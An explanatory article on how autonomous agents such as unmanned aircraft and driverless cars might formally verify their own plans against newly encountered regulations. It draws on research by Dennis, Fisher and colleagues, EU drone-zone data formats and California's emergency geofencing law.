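# Autonomous agents that check their own plans against newly encountered regulations

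## What it takes for an agent to check a plan against a rule

An autonomous agent is a system that chooses and carries out actions without a human approving each one. Unmanned aircraft, driverless cars and software assistants can all be autonomous agents. The rules they work under vary from country to country and change over time. Before releasing an agent, developers can check it against the rules they know about, but not against rules that nobody has written yet or the laws of a country they never expected it to enter. In 2020 the computer scientists Louise Dennis and Michael Fisher suggested that an agent facing such new rules should for now probably stop, though it might one day verify its own plans against them. To judge that idea, it helps to know how engineers build such agents and what a proof about a plan can establish.

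### Beliefs, goals and plans

Agents in this line of research usually follow the "beliefs, desires and intentions" model of programming, which uses psychological words as technical labels. A belief is information that the program stores about itself or its surroundings, which may be incomplete or false. A goal is a situation the program works towards. A plan is either the series of steps an agent intends to take towards a goal or a stored rule for which steps to take in which situation.

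Michael Fisher, Louise Dennis and Matt Webster give an everyday example in *Verifying autonomous systems* (2013) of an agent whose goal is to eat. One of its plans applies when it believes that it has money but no food. Under that plan, it adopts the goal of going to the shop, buys food, adopts the goal of going home, eats, and then stores the belief that it has eaten.

In a robot or an aircraft, a program like this runs on top of other systems. An unmanned aircraft, for example, has its hardware, an autopilot that adjusts the flight continuously, and a decision-making agent above both. Once the agent has picked a destination, the autopilot flies there, and the agent acts again only if the destination changes or something goes wrong. The agent is easier to check than the autopilot. Position, speed and heading vary continuously, so the aircraft's possible motions form a huge and perhaps infinite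 space. The agent rarely uses exact sensor values. It typically receives a yes-or-no alert that a reading has crossed some threshold, and it picks from a finite set of plans, so a computer can check its choices one by one.

One family of methods for checking continuous motion, reachability analysis, works out every state a vehicle could reach from a given start, or every state from which it could end up in danger. According to the survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026), researchers have mostly shown one version of it to work only in small simulations, for example of quadrotors or simplified cars. The traditional form of another version divides the state space into a grid, and the computation it needs grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. This is why Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous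 Systems* (2018), verify the decisions separately and leave the motion to other tools.

Because of this separation, the proof covers what the agent chooses given its beliefs, but not what happens next. Dennis and colleagues show that the agent never believes that something bad happens, which doesn't guarantee that nothing bad happens. A search robot may be proven to leave an area only when it believes that it has found a survivor or that the area is empty, and still miss a person under the rubble. The same limit applies to legal rules, since an aircraft with a wrong belief about its position could make only choices that are lawful according to its beliefs and still fly into forbidden airspace.

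### Regulation, certification and jurisdiction

*Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) defines regulations as the rules, policies and laws that an acknowledged authority sets out to ensure that systems are safe in design and operation. Certification is an independent body's finding that a system complies with them. In most countries, legislation sets the general framework, while public authorities write the detailed rules and supervise compliance.

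A jurisdiction is the territory or field of activity in which an authority's rules apply. An aircraft can change jurisdiction by crossing a border, and a software assistant can do so by taking on a customer abroad. Developers may not anticipate how the rules differ. Fisher and colleagues note that German law, when they wrote, did not let drivers break the speed limit even in life-threatening situations. A car designed to speed briefly to escape a crash would have to behave differently under that law.

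Certification normally comes before deployment and depends on conditions not changing afterwards. In *Runtime Certification*, Rushby (2008) points out that traditional approaches need the software, the system around it and all the supporting evidence in final form. Fisher and colleagues add that certifiers often assume the hazards are finite, can be identified beforehand and will not change during the system's lifetime.

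Calinescu, Ghezzi and colleagues (2012), in *Self-Adaptive Software Needs Quantitative Verification at Runtime*, put the underlying logic in one line:

S, D ⊨ R

Here S is the specification of what the software does, D is the set of assumptions about its surroundings, and R is the set of requirements. The line means that if the software behaves as S describes and the world behaves as D describes, then R holds. When the world departs from D, the proof no longer establishes whether R holds. When an authority replaces R with new rules, the old proof remains valid but doesn't show that the software meets them. Calinescu and colleagues concentrate on changes in D. An agent that enters a new jurisdiction faces a change in R, and quite possibly in D as well, since traffic may behave differently there. The traditional remedy is maintenance, in which developers take the software back, alter it, test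 it again and redeploy it, but this is of little use for an aircraft already in the air.

Some researchers want certification to continue throughout a system's life. *Dynamic Certification for Autonomous Systems* (2022) treats formal models as living documents that record design and deployment decisions over that time. Continuing certification matters more for agents with machine-learned parts, because developers may update those parts after release. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes certification based on a single pre-deployment snapshot as poorly suited to such systems.

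### Proving that a plan obeys a rule

Formal verification means proving mathematically that every possible behaviour of a model or program satisfies a formal requirement, which is a rule written in a logic with exact meaning. In model checking, a program called a model checker does this automatically by searching all the states that a model can reach. If it finds a violation, it returns a counterexample, which is the sequence of events that leads to the violation. Program model checking runs the search on the agent's actual code, which avoids the risk that the model and the code differ but is typically much slower.

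Formal requirements for agents lean heavily on two operators. The first, written □, means "always", or at all future moments. The second, written ◇, means "eventually", or at some future moment. A third symbol, B, marks what the agent believes. British aviation rules, for example, forbid an aircraft to taxi in certain parts of an aerodrome without permission. The version in *Verifying autonomous systems* is:

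□(B taxiing ⇒ B taxiClearanceGiven)

In words, it is always the case that if the agent believes it is taxiing, it believes it has clearance to do so.

Dennis's later keynote paper, also titled *Verifying Autonomous Systems*, uses an agent small enough to check by hand. The agent has two plans: to stop if it believes there is an obstacle, and to follow the path if it believes there is a path. The rule requires the agent to try to stop whenever it believes there is an obstacle. Two yes-or-no perceptions give four combinations, and what the agent does in each depends on which plan has priority.

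| What the agent believes | Stop plan has priority | Path plan has priority |
|---|---|---|
| No obstacle, no path | Neither plan applies | Neither plan applies |
| Obstacle, no path | Stops | Stops |
| No obstacle, path | Follows the path | Follows the path |
| Obstacle and path | Stops | Follows the path and breaks the rule |

If the priorities are reversed, the agent still behaves properly in three of the four cases. Each plan looks sensible on its own, and a tester who tried obstacles and paths one at a time would find no fault. A model checker tries all four cases and returns the fourth as a counterexample. Dennis reports that her method typically finds errors like this, where the programmer got the priorities or the behaviour wrong for several events happening together.

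Even this rule needs some care in translation, because the English sentence does not specify whether the agent must stop at once or may stop later, and a formula must. The formula □(B obstacle ⇒ A stop), where A marks an action, requires the agent to stop immediately, while □(B obstacle ⇒ ◇A stop) lets it stop later. A checker verifies the plan against whichever formula it is given, so it will not detect that the wrong one was chosen.

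### Why the search grows so fast

Four cases are easy to check, but the number of cases doubles with each added perception. With n yes-or-no perceptions there are 2ⁿ combinations at each step, so 4 perceptions give 16 and 20 give more than a million. The agent also acts over time, and any combination can follow any other, so k steps give (2ⁿ)ᵏ possible sequences. For 4 perceptions and 10 steps that is 16¹⁰, or about 1.1 trillion. Model checkers do not have to check each sequence separately, because many of them lead to the same state, but there can still be too many states for the available time and memory. Researchers call this state explosion. New rules can make it worse. For example, a rule about restricted airspace may force the agent to track whether it is in such airspace, which doubles the combinations at every step.

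The usual solution is to assume that some combinations never occur. Dennis describes a cruise control agent with four perceptions: it is safe to accelerate, the car is at the speed limit, the driver is braking, and the driver is accelerating. Assuming that no driver brakes and accelerates at once rules out 4 of the 16 combinations. Her team also assumed that drivers accelerate only when it is safe. Together, the two assumptions cut the search from 4,906 states to 1,677 and the time from about 32 minutes to about eight.

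But drivers may not behave as the proof assumes. The original program could override a driver who tried to accelerate in an unsafe situation. The team removed that safeguard, and the faulty program still passed verification because the assumptions excluded the situation in which it would fail. They then ran it in a simulated motorway where the driver could accelerate at any time. Separate software that compared events with the assumptions detected the mismatch and issued a warning. Simplifying assumptions in a proof are reasonable if they are monitored while the program runs.

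### Three kinds of checking

That watching software was doing runtime monitoring, which is easy to confuse with verifying a plan at runtime, partly because researchers use similar terms for different kinds of checks. Leucker and Schallhart (2008), in *A Brief Account of Runtime Verification*, use "runtime verification" for techniques that check whether a run of a system satisfies or violates a given property. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (2024) uses the same term for checking all possible futures of a run that has already begun. Calinescu and colleagues use "quantitative verification at runtime" for checking a changed software configuration before the software adopts it. Distinguishing three activities makes the terms less confusing.

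Verification before deployment covers every behaviour the model allows, and developers can let it run for hours if needed. Its guarantee holds only for rules the developers knew at the time and environments that match their assumptions.

Runtime monitoring checks the events of a single execution as they happen, which takes much less computation than checking every possible execution. It can also work where no model is available, as Bollig (2026) explains in *Runtime Verification*. A new rule poses no special difficulty once someone has written it as a formula about events the monitor can see. However, the guarantees are modest. Leucker and Schallhart argue that a monitor needs three verdicts: true, false and inconclusive. For the rule "never enter this zone", the verdict becomes false if the aircraft enters, and until then it is inconclusive because the aircraft might still enter later. For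 "eventually report to the tower", the verdict becomes true when the report goes out and remains inconclusive until then, however long that takes. If the report were due within five minutes, the verdict would become false once the deadline passed without one.

The more serious weakness is that a monitor may detect a violation too late to prevent it. In the two-plan agent with the wrong priorities, a monitor would raise no alarm until an obstacle and a path appeared together, and by then the robot would be moving. Fisher and colleagues conclude that monitoring is unsuitable for critical safety properties, where even a detected violation is unacceptable. Predictive monitors try to warn earlier by forecasting what the system will do next, but their warnings can only be as good as the forecasts.

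In runtime self-verification, which Dennis and Fisher had in mind, a deployed agent checks its own plans against the rules that apply to it before acting on them. If the check succeeds, it gives a guarantee similar to the one from verification before deployment, that every behaviour the plan allows within the model satisfies the rule. In the two-plan example, the agent would find the dangerous fourth case before it moved. The task can also be smaller than verification before deployment, because the agent may only need to check what it is about to do from its current situation.

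Chandler, Porr and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Model Checking for Closed-Loop Robot Reactive Planning*, showed that a model checker can run on board a real, low-powered robot and produce plans several steps long. Standard model checkers are not designed for real-time tasks, so the team built a stripped-down one into the robot's code. They kept the number of states small by modelling only a temporary snapshot of the immediate surroundings. To find a path, they gave the checker the claim that no suitable path exists. The counterexample that refutes this claim is the path the robot follows. This is encouraging, but the robot only had to avoid obstacles, which is much simpler than obeying a body of law. The result also holds only if the surroundings stay still, the robot's movements stay within tolerance and the sensor noise stays within known bounds.

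An agent that meets a new rule has limited time between learning of the rule and having to act under it. If the search does not finish in that time, the agent has no behaviour proved to satisfy the rules now in force, so it needs a fallback such as stopping, turning back or handing over to a person. It also needs a fallback if the rule is available only as ordinary legal prose, which a model checker cannot use.

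## An unmanned aircraft enters airspace with unfamiliar rules

The idea that an agent might check itself against unfamiliar law comes from Dennis and Fisher's *Verifiable Self-Aware Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (2020), under the heading "Is It Legal?". The article is mainly about self-awareness in an engineering sense. An agent built from explicit beliefs, goals and plans contains a description of its own decision-making that other programs can read. People can use that description to find out why the agent did something, and a model checker can use it to prove what the agent will choose. Having the agent run the checker on itself is a fairly small further step.

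In a 2013 article with Matt Webster, Dennis and Fisher had already written that they wanted to explore how an agent might reason about new plans to make sure that carrying them out would not violate any important properties. The requirements stay the same in that case, whereas an aircraft that crosses a border has to check its existing plans against changed requirements.

### What researchers proved before take-off

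The 2020 proposal starts from an experiment with a simulated aircraft. Webster, Cameron and colleagues describe the experiment in detail in *Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Model Checking and Simulation*. They wrote a decision-making agent called the Executive to fly a virtual aircraft through simulated British airspace. Dennis and Fisher say it has 36 plans. The Executive handles a whole flight, from the ramp at one airport to the ramp at the next, and decides, for example, when to taxi and where to fly. It gets its information from seven subsystems, including a detect-and-avoid sensor, a route planner and a link to air traffic control. The Executive polls each subsystem in turn, which prevents a flood of messages and limits the number of states a model checker has to search.

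The team then used a program model checker to test the Executive against part of the Rules of the Air, the British regulations on how to fly. Of their 23 formal requirements, the first seven translate rules from the regulations. Most of the others express airmanship, which is conduct expected of a competent pilot but not spelled out in the regulations, such as checking the fuel before taxiing. Webster and colleagues warn that the written rules may be incomplete, inaccurate or even inconsistent with one another, and that breaking one is sometimes the safest action.

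One of the rules applies when two aircraft approach each other head-on and might collide. It requires that "each shall alter its course to the right". Dennis and Fisher give the formal version as:

□(B detected_aircraft ⇒ ◇ B engage(emergency_avoid))

The formula means that whenever the agent believes it has detected an aircraft, it will eventually believe that it has engaged its emergency avoidance manoeuvre. The original experiment used the same formula with different names, and the Executive satisfied it.

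The formula does not include turning right because, in this aircraft, the Executive only decides to avoid the other aircraft, and the route planner then works out a path to the right. Webster and colleagues use the same formula for two more rules, one that requires the commander to take all possible measures to avoid a collision and one that forbids flying dangerously close to other aircraft. They consider this adequate because the Executive can respond to an intruder only by switching to emergency avoidance.

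That is reasonable for one aircraft under one set of rules, but it causes trouble when the rules change. Suppose another country required aircraft to turn left. The Executive would still pass a check against the formula above, and the aircraft would then turn the wrong way. To catch the error, the formula would have to include the direction, as the version in the 2013 article by Dennis, Fisher and Webster did:

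□(B objectIsApproaching ⇒ B direction(right))

With "left" in place of "right", a checker would reject an agent that turned right.

A formula can also omit a rule's numbers. Under another British rule, an aircraft that cannot contact its destination by radio must not set off for a destination in a control zone if forecasts put visibility there below 10 kilometres or the cloud ceiling below 1,500 feet. The formal version refers only to beliefs that visibility or cloud is "low", and other parts of the aircraft determine what counts as low. The agent can detect only differences between countries' rules that change the formula, so if a neighbouring country set the visibility limit at 15 kilometres, the Executive would pass again even if its instruments still used the British figure.

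### Avoiding a collision in time

Even for the British rule, the proof leaves open when the aircraft will act and whether the manoeuvre will work.

The formula's "eventually" sets no deadline. Suppose two aircraft fly straight at each other at 160 knots each. They close at about 540 feet per second, so if the sensor detects the other aircraft at 20,000 feet, they meet in about 37 seconds. An agent that took a minute to engage the manoeuvre would still satisfy the formula. The checker would not detect the problem, because the model it searches contains no positions or speeds, only an alert that another aircraft is there. The 2013 formula has no "eventually", so it requires an immediate response, which may be too strict for an agent that needs a few steps to react to an alert. A deadline in seconds would require a model that includes time.

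Whether the manoeuvre keeps the aircraft apart depends on how they move, and Webster and colleagues studied this separately. They took the rule that an aircraft must stay at least 500 feet from people, vehicles and structures, and applied it to other aircraft as well. They built a second model with explicit headings, speeds and positions, and reduced the Executive to the plans it needed for avoidance. In this model, a single intruder flew straight at the unmanned aircraft, with both at constant altitude.

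In this model the two aircraft came no closer than 1,129 feet. A more realistic flight simulator gave 820 feet for the same encounter, so the model's margin above the 500-foot legal minimum was nearly twice the simulator's. The results differed partly because the modelled aircraft changed heading instantly. When the team gave it the simulator's turn rate of 0.83 degrees per second, the closest distance fell to 929 feet. The checker then confirmed that the aircraft stayed at least 500 feet apart at every sensor range tested, from 16,700 to 20,000 feet in one-metre steps. This is good evidence for one kind of encounter, but it doesn't cover an intruder that climbs or two intruders at once.

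A more detailed model can leave some of the agent's responses unchecked. With a simple yes-or-no alert, the checker tries both values and examines what the agent does in each case. In a model with real positions, the intruder might never come close enough to trigger the sensor, and the checker would then never examine the agent's response to the alert. Webster and colleagues suggest using several models with different levels of detail. They could choose models to suit each rule because they had read the rules beforehand. An agent that received a new rule in flight would have to choose a model itself or receive a suitable one with the rule.

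### Reusing, stopping or verifying

Dennis and Fisher consider what an unmanned aircraft should do when it enters a jurisdiction with different rules. If the developers have already verified behaviour for that jurisdiction, the agent can use it. An aircraft might carry one set of plans for Britain and another for France, and switch at the border. This needs no new technology, since the developers do the proofs before deployment and the agent only has to recognise where it is. The developers would be wise to verify the switch as well, since the aircraft could cross the border halfway through a manoeuvre begun under the old rules. But this approach works only for places that somebody anticipated, and only until the authorities there change the rules.

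Dennis and Fisher think an agent that has never seen the rules before should most likely stop, if it can. A car can pull over, but an aircraft in flight would have to land, circle or turn back, and any of these could break a rule or create a new danger. Webster and colleagues assume that a remote pilot can take control at any time, which would be another fallback as long as the radio link worked.

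Dennis and Fisher suggest that in future the agent might verify its own plans. An authority would publish its rules in a formal language, and an arriving agent would check its plans against them and explain any mismatch. This would depend on formal rules being available and on much faster verification. They report no experiment in which an agent did it. In the work on the Rules of the Air, people selected the rules, wrote the formulas and ran the checker before the simulated aircraft took off, so that work doesn't show an agent checking its own plans either.

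The experiment shows that developers can prepare for some changes without knowing exactly what they will be. The Executive's environment subsystem passes on notices about bad weather, closed airspace and changed rules at aerodromes. Webster and colleagues proved that the Executive always keeps checking this subsystem for notices, and that it eventually diverts whenever it receives one about affected airspace. The formula uses variables for the location, radius and height of the affected area, so one proof made before the flight covers closures anywhere.

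An airspace closure announced mid-flight is a new fact under a rule the developers have already handled. A different kind of restriction, such as one that lets aircraft in if they have permission, would be a new rule. The Executive might still obey it by treating the zone as closed, but nobody would have proved that it handles permission correctly. Developers could reduce the need for self-verification by writing more of their requirements with variables, so that more legal changes count as new facts rather than new rules.

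### A constructed example: the forbidden zone

An invented case, which does not come from Dennis and Fisher, shows how a check in flight could go. An aircraft on its way to an airfield enters a country that forbids aircraft to enter a certain zone without permission. The country publishes the rule as a formula, which has the same shape as the British rule on taxi clearance:

□(B in_zone ⇒ B permission)

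The agent has three plans for reaching the airfield, listed here in order of preference. In Direct, it flies straight through the zone. In Request, it asks for permission shortly before the zone and then crosses it. In Detour, it flies around the zone. The agent's own model contains no map, so the route planner must work out from the coordinates whether a route crosses the zone and give the agent a yes-or-no answer.

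The checker starts with Direct, the current plan. The agent never asks for permission, and in the model nobody grants it unasked. The aircraft flies to the boundary and enters the zone. The agent then believes it is in the zone and does not believe it has permission, so the formula is false. The checker returns these events as a counterexample, and the agent tries its next plan.

| Plan | Possible events | Does the plan obey the rule? |
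|---|---|---|
| Direct | Reaches the zone and enters without permission | No |
| Request | Asks, receives permission and enters | Yes |
| Request | Asks, receives no reply and enters anyway | No |
| Detour | Turns away before the zone and flies around it | Yes |

Request also fails. It might work on most days, but the programmer forgot to make the aircraft wait for a reply, so it enters even when none comes. Detour passes because the aircraft never enters the zone.

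But the agent shouldn't adopt Detour yet. The formula is only a prohibition, so an aircraft that circled outside the zone until it ran out of fuel would also satisfy it. The agent still has to check that Detour reaches the airfield with enough fuel left. It must also recheck the older rules, because ruling out Direct and Request changes which plan applies in which situation. With the two-plan robot, a change like this was enough to break a rule.

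The agent can also use the counterexamples to explain problems with its plans to its operator. It could report that its usual route enters the zone without permission, and that its plan for requesting permission fails if nobody replies. The operator could then call the authority or tell the agent to take the detour.

### After the check fails

In this example, the agent had a lawful plan in reserve. Dennis and Fisher say that an agent should explain a mismatch when it finds one, but they do not specify what else it should do. It might try other plans, ask a person, stop, or repair the plan that failed. Repair would be the most useful option in an unfamiliar country, where none of the stored plans may be lawful, but it is also the hardest.

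An error that Webster and colleagues found in the Executive shows the work involved. They required the agent to delete every stored fuel reading eventually, so that it would never hold two readings and rely on the wrong one. The checker reported a violation but gave little other detail. The researchers ran the check again in a slower mode that displays the agent's state at every step, and saw a leftover fuel reading after landing. They suspected the landing plans, but those were sound. They eventually found that the agent had failed to delete a reading it took before taxiing out. Adding one instruction fixed the problem. Simulated flights had not revealed the error because the aircraft always carried enough fuel for the scenario.

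An agent that repaired its own plans would have to work this out alone. It would also have to consider that the error might be in the formula rather than the plan, which is a real possibility if someone has only recently translated the rule into a formula.

Sometimes an agent cannot repair its plan because the rules conflict. British rules require an aircraft near an aerodrome to make all its turns to the left unless instructed otherwise. Read literally, this contradicts the duty to turn right when another aircraft approaches head-on. In the 2013 article, Dennis, Fisher and Webster limited their formula for the aerodrome rule to turns made for navigation, which permits an emergency turn to the right. They add that formal verification can expose inconsistencies in the rules. This is useful before deployment, when people can discuss the conflict and decide which rule should take priority. In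 flight, an agent with two contradictory formulas would find that every plan fails in the situation where they conflict, and it could not determine from the counterexamples which rule matters more.

### How long the check may take

Dennis and Fisher call for much faster verification but do not say how long a check in flight may take. On speed, they cite *Property-based slicing for agent verification* (2009), by Bordini, Fisher and colleagues. Slicing removes the parts of an agent's program that cannot affect the rule in question, so the checker has less to search. When Bordini's team tried it on an agent program based on planetary rovers, it cut the time to check one property by 61%, according to Winikoff, Dennis and Fisher in *Slicing Agent Programs for more Efficient Verification*.

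This saving is useful but small compared with what an aircraft would need. In 2012, the checker took almost two hours to confirm that single requirement after the Executive's fuel plans were repaired. If slicing saved 61% here too, the check would still take about 46 minutes. The failed check had taken less than six minutes, because a checker can stop at the first violation but must finish the search to confirm that there are none. An agent might therefore learn fairly quickly that its current plan is unlawful but need much longer to confirm that another plan is lawful.

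Slicing also depends on the rule, so the agent would have to slice its program again for each new rule. Bordini and colleagues sliced programs by hand. Winikoff and colleagues later automated the more complex parts of an improved method but still did some steps manually. An agent in flight would need software that did every step.

### Who would write the formulas

Dennis and Fisher also leave open who would write the formal rules. An aviation authority could not use the head-on formula as a rule for all aircraft, because it refers to emergency_avoid, a name inside one aircraft's program. Other programs might call the manoeuvre something else or not have it. The authority would have to write rules in terms of things that every aircraft has, such as position, heading and distance from others.

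Somebody would then have to connect those public terms to each agent's beliefs. The manufacturer is the obvious candidate, since it knows how the agent works and could make the connections before deployment without knowing which rules would come later. But the checker would not detect any mistakes the manufacturer made. In the constructed example, suppose the manufacturer had connected the public term "permission" to the agent's record of having asked for permission. The faulty Request plan would then pass the check, and the aircraft would enter the zone without having received an answer.

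## Regulations published in a form machines can read

An agent can check its plans against a new rule only if it can get the rule in a form a program can use. Some authorities now publish rules this way, mostly ones that consist of a place, a time and a limit, such as the rules for the European Union's drone zones.

### Drone zones as data

A drone zone is a block of airspace where a national authority allows, restricts or forbids drone flights. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2019), a country can ban drones from a zone, require prior permission, or admit only certain classes of drone. Since January 2022, countries have had to publish their zones, including the times when they apply, "in a common unique digital format".

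The regulation does not name the zone format, but guidance in *Easy Access Rules for Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2024), a handbook from the EU's aviation safety agency (EASA), recommends ED-269, a specification from the standards body EUROCAE. EUROCAE published a newer specification, ED-318, in February 2024 as *Technical Specification for Geographical Zones and U-Space data provision and exchange* (2024). EASA changed its guidance in September 2025, but none of the changes listed in its *Explanatory Note to ED Decision 2025/018/R* (2025) concerns the zone format.

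A zone record gives the zone's outline, its lower and upper limits, the times when it applies and the kind of restriction. EASA gives the example of a zone open to drones that weigh no more than 1.5 kg and fly below 50 metres. With ∧ for "and", that rule becomes:

□(in_zone ⇒ (mass ≤ 1.5 kg ∧ height < 50 m))

Developers can write such a formula once, with variables for the outline, mass and height, whose values come from each new record. Webster and colleagues did this for airspace closures.

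### What happens in flight

Under European law, the remote pilot must obtain up-to-date zone information before the flight and obey the limits during it. The drone's geo-awareness function detects when the aircraft may be about to breach a limit and alerts the pilot.

CEN's *Aerospace series* (March 2026), a European standard, sets out what this function must do. The function handles a zone's boundaries and times but no other conditions. In EASA's example, it could warn the pilot that the drone was approaching the zone, but it would not check the drone's weight. The standard also assumes that zone data need no update during a flight. Some drones also have geofencing, an optional function that automatically steers them away from a zone.

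For riskier flights that need an authorisation, the law largely avoids the situation that Dennis and Fisher had in mind, because people check the operation against local conditions before take-off. An operator planning such a flight in another member state must first apply to that state's authority, giving the location and any changes to the safety measures that local conditions require. The flight may start only after the authority confirms that the measures are satisfactory.

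The EU has a separate system for restrictions that appear during a flight. It applies in "U-space", airspace where drones may fly only with the support of certain digital services. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2021/664* (2021), an operator submits each planned flight to a certified service provider. The provider compares the plan with other flights and current restrictions, then accepts or rejects it. During the flight, the provider must keep checking the authorisation against new restrictions, and change or withdraw it if necessary.

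This comes close to checking a plan against new rules in flight, but a service on the ground does the checking. The check is also much simpler than formal verification. The provider can check whether a route crosses a newly closed area, but it doesn't prove what the drone will do when the authorisation changes. The operator has to cover that with contingency procedures.

The system may also become less strict in quieter airspace. In 2026 EASA proposed letting countries require only some of the services there, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA issues its proposals to introduce a “U-space light” category*. Drones would then rely less on resolving conflicts before take-off and more on traffic information in flight.

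### Missing and unusable files

A common format is of little use to an agent if countries do not publish files in it. DroneTrake, a company that serves drone operators, surveyed about 30 European countries and last checked its results in September 2026. According to Unmanned Airspace's *Just eleven European countries publish UAS geo zone information in correct format*, 11 countries published a file that others may build into their own software. Four more, including Germany and Spain, published a file without granting that permission, and 14 published none. The 14 include EU members Belgium, Italy and Poland, as well as several countries outside the EU, such as Serbia and Georgia.

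Finland's file contains 731 zones, and anyone can download it in a single request. Italy also keeps its zones up to date, but publishes them in documents written for people, on a portal that bars users from sharing the data, and through a machine service with restricted access.

*EASA and DJI collaborate to improve awareness*, an article in the trade publication Unmanned Airspace, gives a more favourable account. It describes national zone maps as fully available from January 2026 and reports that class-labelled drones made by DJI now rely only on official data. Both accounts could be right, since a country can publish a map for people to look at without offering a file that any agent can download.

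Some of the published data also come with warnings. The Irish Aviation Authority labels the file on its *UAS Geographical Zones* page "reference only" and tells pilots to consult notices of temporary restrictions as well. EASA's common European map is a demonstration covering two countries, and operators may not use it to plan flights yet. An agent could prove that its plan satisfies every rule in such a file and still break a temporary restriction that the file omits.

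### Rules that appear during a drive

On roads, the equivalent of a zone record is a digital traffic order, which is a speed limit, closure or similar restriction that an authority publishes as data. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 lets ministers require traffic authorities to supply such information. In the United States, the Federal Highway Administration began developing a prototype database of traffic regulations for automated vehicles in 2021, according to the survey *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (Manas, Keser and Knoll, 2025).

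Emergency officials in California can change where a driverless car may go during a drive. Assembly Bill 1777, a 2024 law with provisions that took effect on 1 July 2026, authorises them to send an "emergency geofencing message" to the manufacturer, which must then direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area within two minutes (California Legislature, 2026). Rodriguez (2026) reported in *Driverless cars can now get citations* that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) announced new regulations, including these emergency restrictions, at the end of April 2026.

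The message goes to the company, so the car does not have to find or interpret the rule. Two minutes would be far too short for a check like the two-hour check on the Executive's fuel requirement. But every message has the same basic content, an area and a duration, so developers can verify the car's response in advance, as they can for drone zones.

### One rule, several formulas

Even a rule this simple leaves its translator with choices. The translation needs a way to put a deadline on "eventually", which metric temporal logic provides. Here ◇≤2 means "at some moment within the next two minutes", and U means "until". At least three formulas could represent the California rule:

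| Formula | Meaning | What it permits |
|---|---|---|
| □(message ⇒ ◇≤2 directed) | The company directs its cars within two minutes | A car that stays in the area after receiving the direction |
| □(message ⇒ ◇≤2 outside) | Each car is outside the area at some moment within two minutes | A car that leaves and drives straight back |
| □(message ⇒ ◇≤2 (outside U ended)) | Each car is outside within two minutes and stays out until the ban ends | Driving in the area for up to two minutes after the message |

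The law's wording does not make clear which is right. It requires a manufacturer "to direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area" within two minutes. That could be the deadline for the manufacturer to send the direction or for the cars to leave. The first reading seems more natural, because the duty falls on the manufacturer. However, a formula about the manufacturer's messages is not much use for checking a car's plan.

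The word "or" in "leave or avoid" causes another problem, because in logic a car that left the area and came straight back would satisfy the duty. A commentary on the legal blog Inside Global Tech describes the duty as to "leave and avoid" the area. Most readers would see little difference between the two wordings, since a car inside the area leaves it and a car outside avoids it.

The translator also has to decide when the ban ends. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the department amended its draft definition of an "avoidance area" to match the statute after stakeholders objected that the two were inconsistent. The ban lasts for the duration the official first gives, or longer if the official extends it. A formula that fixed the end time when the message arrived would let cars back in too early after an extension.

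A car may be unable to move because a fire engine is blocking the street. Under the third formula, it breaks the rule whatever it does, so a checker would reject every plan. The translator could add an exception for blocked cars, but would then have to define "blocked". A car that stops where it is as a fallback would also break the rule.

### "Safe" and "reasonable"

Other rules give no number to put into a formula. The EU's drone regulation requires pilots in its lowest-risk category to keep the drone within 120 metres of the ground, with some exceptions, and at "a safe distance from people". A program can check the height limit against a height reading, but somebody has to decide what distance is safe before it can check the other rule.

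Researchers have faced the same problem with cars. Manas and colleagues describe formal versions of the rule that a driver must keep a safe distance from the vehicle ahead, which come down to requiring a gap of at least d_min. One way to calculate d_min is to ask how much space the following car needs if the car ahead brakes hard:

d_min = v·t + v²/(2b) − u²/(2a)

Here v is the following car's speed, t its reaction time and b its braking rate, while u and a are the speed and braking rate of the car ahead. If both cars travel at 30 metres per second (about 108 km/h) and brake equally hard, the minimum gap is 15 metres with a reaction time of half a second and 45 metres with one and a half seconds. If the car ahead can brake at 8 metres per second squared and the follower at only 6, the minimum gap grows by about 19 metres. A plan that keeps a 20-metre gap is therefore lawful under some of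 these assumptions and unlawful under others, and the phrase "safe distance" does not specify which to use.

Some logics can also measure how well a plan satisfies a rule. If a rule requires a gap of at least 15 metres and a plan leaves 20, the margin is 5 metres. An agent can use such margins to choose between lawful plans, but somebody still has to set the minimum.

Words about a person's judgement are harder to translate into a formula. For some flights, a drone pilot must plan the operation so that he or she "reasonably expects that no uninvolved person will be overflown". A translator might write that the agent must believe that nobody is below. An agent with a poor camera could satisfy that formula by failing to notice people. To capture "reasonably", the formula would need to specify the evidence the agent must have, such as a recent image of the whole route.

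### Translation since 2020

In 2020 Fisher and colleagues wrote that it was not possible to turn written standards into formal specifications that checking tools could use. They defined standards as documents, usually written by panels of experts, that give guidance on how to prove compliance. They added that most existing standards contained little or nothing about autonomy and uncertainty.

Writing individual traffic rules in a form machines can read now looks feasible. Manas and colleagues describe formal versions of rules for German motorways, and of right-of-way and traffic light rules at urban intersections. In one proposed method, translators rewrite the law first in structured English and then in logic, and legal experts check the result. But encoding a whole traffic code takes so much work that researchers often start with a small part of one. Drone zones require much less of this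 work because authorities publish the limits as data, so nobody has to extract them from legal prose.

Language models could speed up the translation of regulations into machine-readable form. In one experimental system in the survey, a program finds the traffic laws that apply to a situation, and a language model interprets them for the car's planner. The system handles regional differences in the law, but the model's output is in ordinary language rather than formulas.

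If a model wrote formulas instead, even a low error rate would matter. A model that translated 95% of rules correctly, with independent errors, would get all the rules in a set of 20 right only about 36% of the time. Checking the grammar of the formulas would not catch these errors, since all three versions of the California rule are well formed. A person could test each formula on concrete cases, such as a car that leaves the area and returns, and compare the results with what the law requires.

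### When rules contradict each other

Correct translations of two countries' laws can still contradict each other. The German ban on emergency speeding, which Fisher and colleagues attribute to the principle that nobody should endanger one person to save another, would conflict with a law that allowed it. Usually an agent can obey both laws, because only one applies at a time. Developers can attach each rule to its territory:

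□(in_A ⇒ rule_A) ∧ □(in_B ⇒ rule_B)

Rules that are consistent within each country can still conflict at the border. In an invented example, country A requires drones near the border to fly above 100 metres, while country B requires them to fly below 80. A drone can obey either rule, but it cannot drop 20 metres at the instant it crosses, so no crossing is lawful. A checker would find this conflict only if its model included height and how fast the drone can descend.

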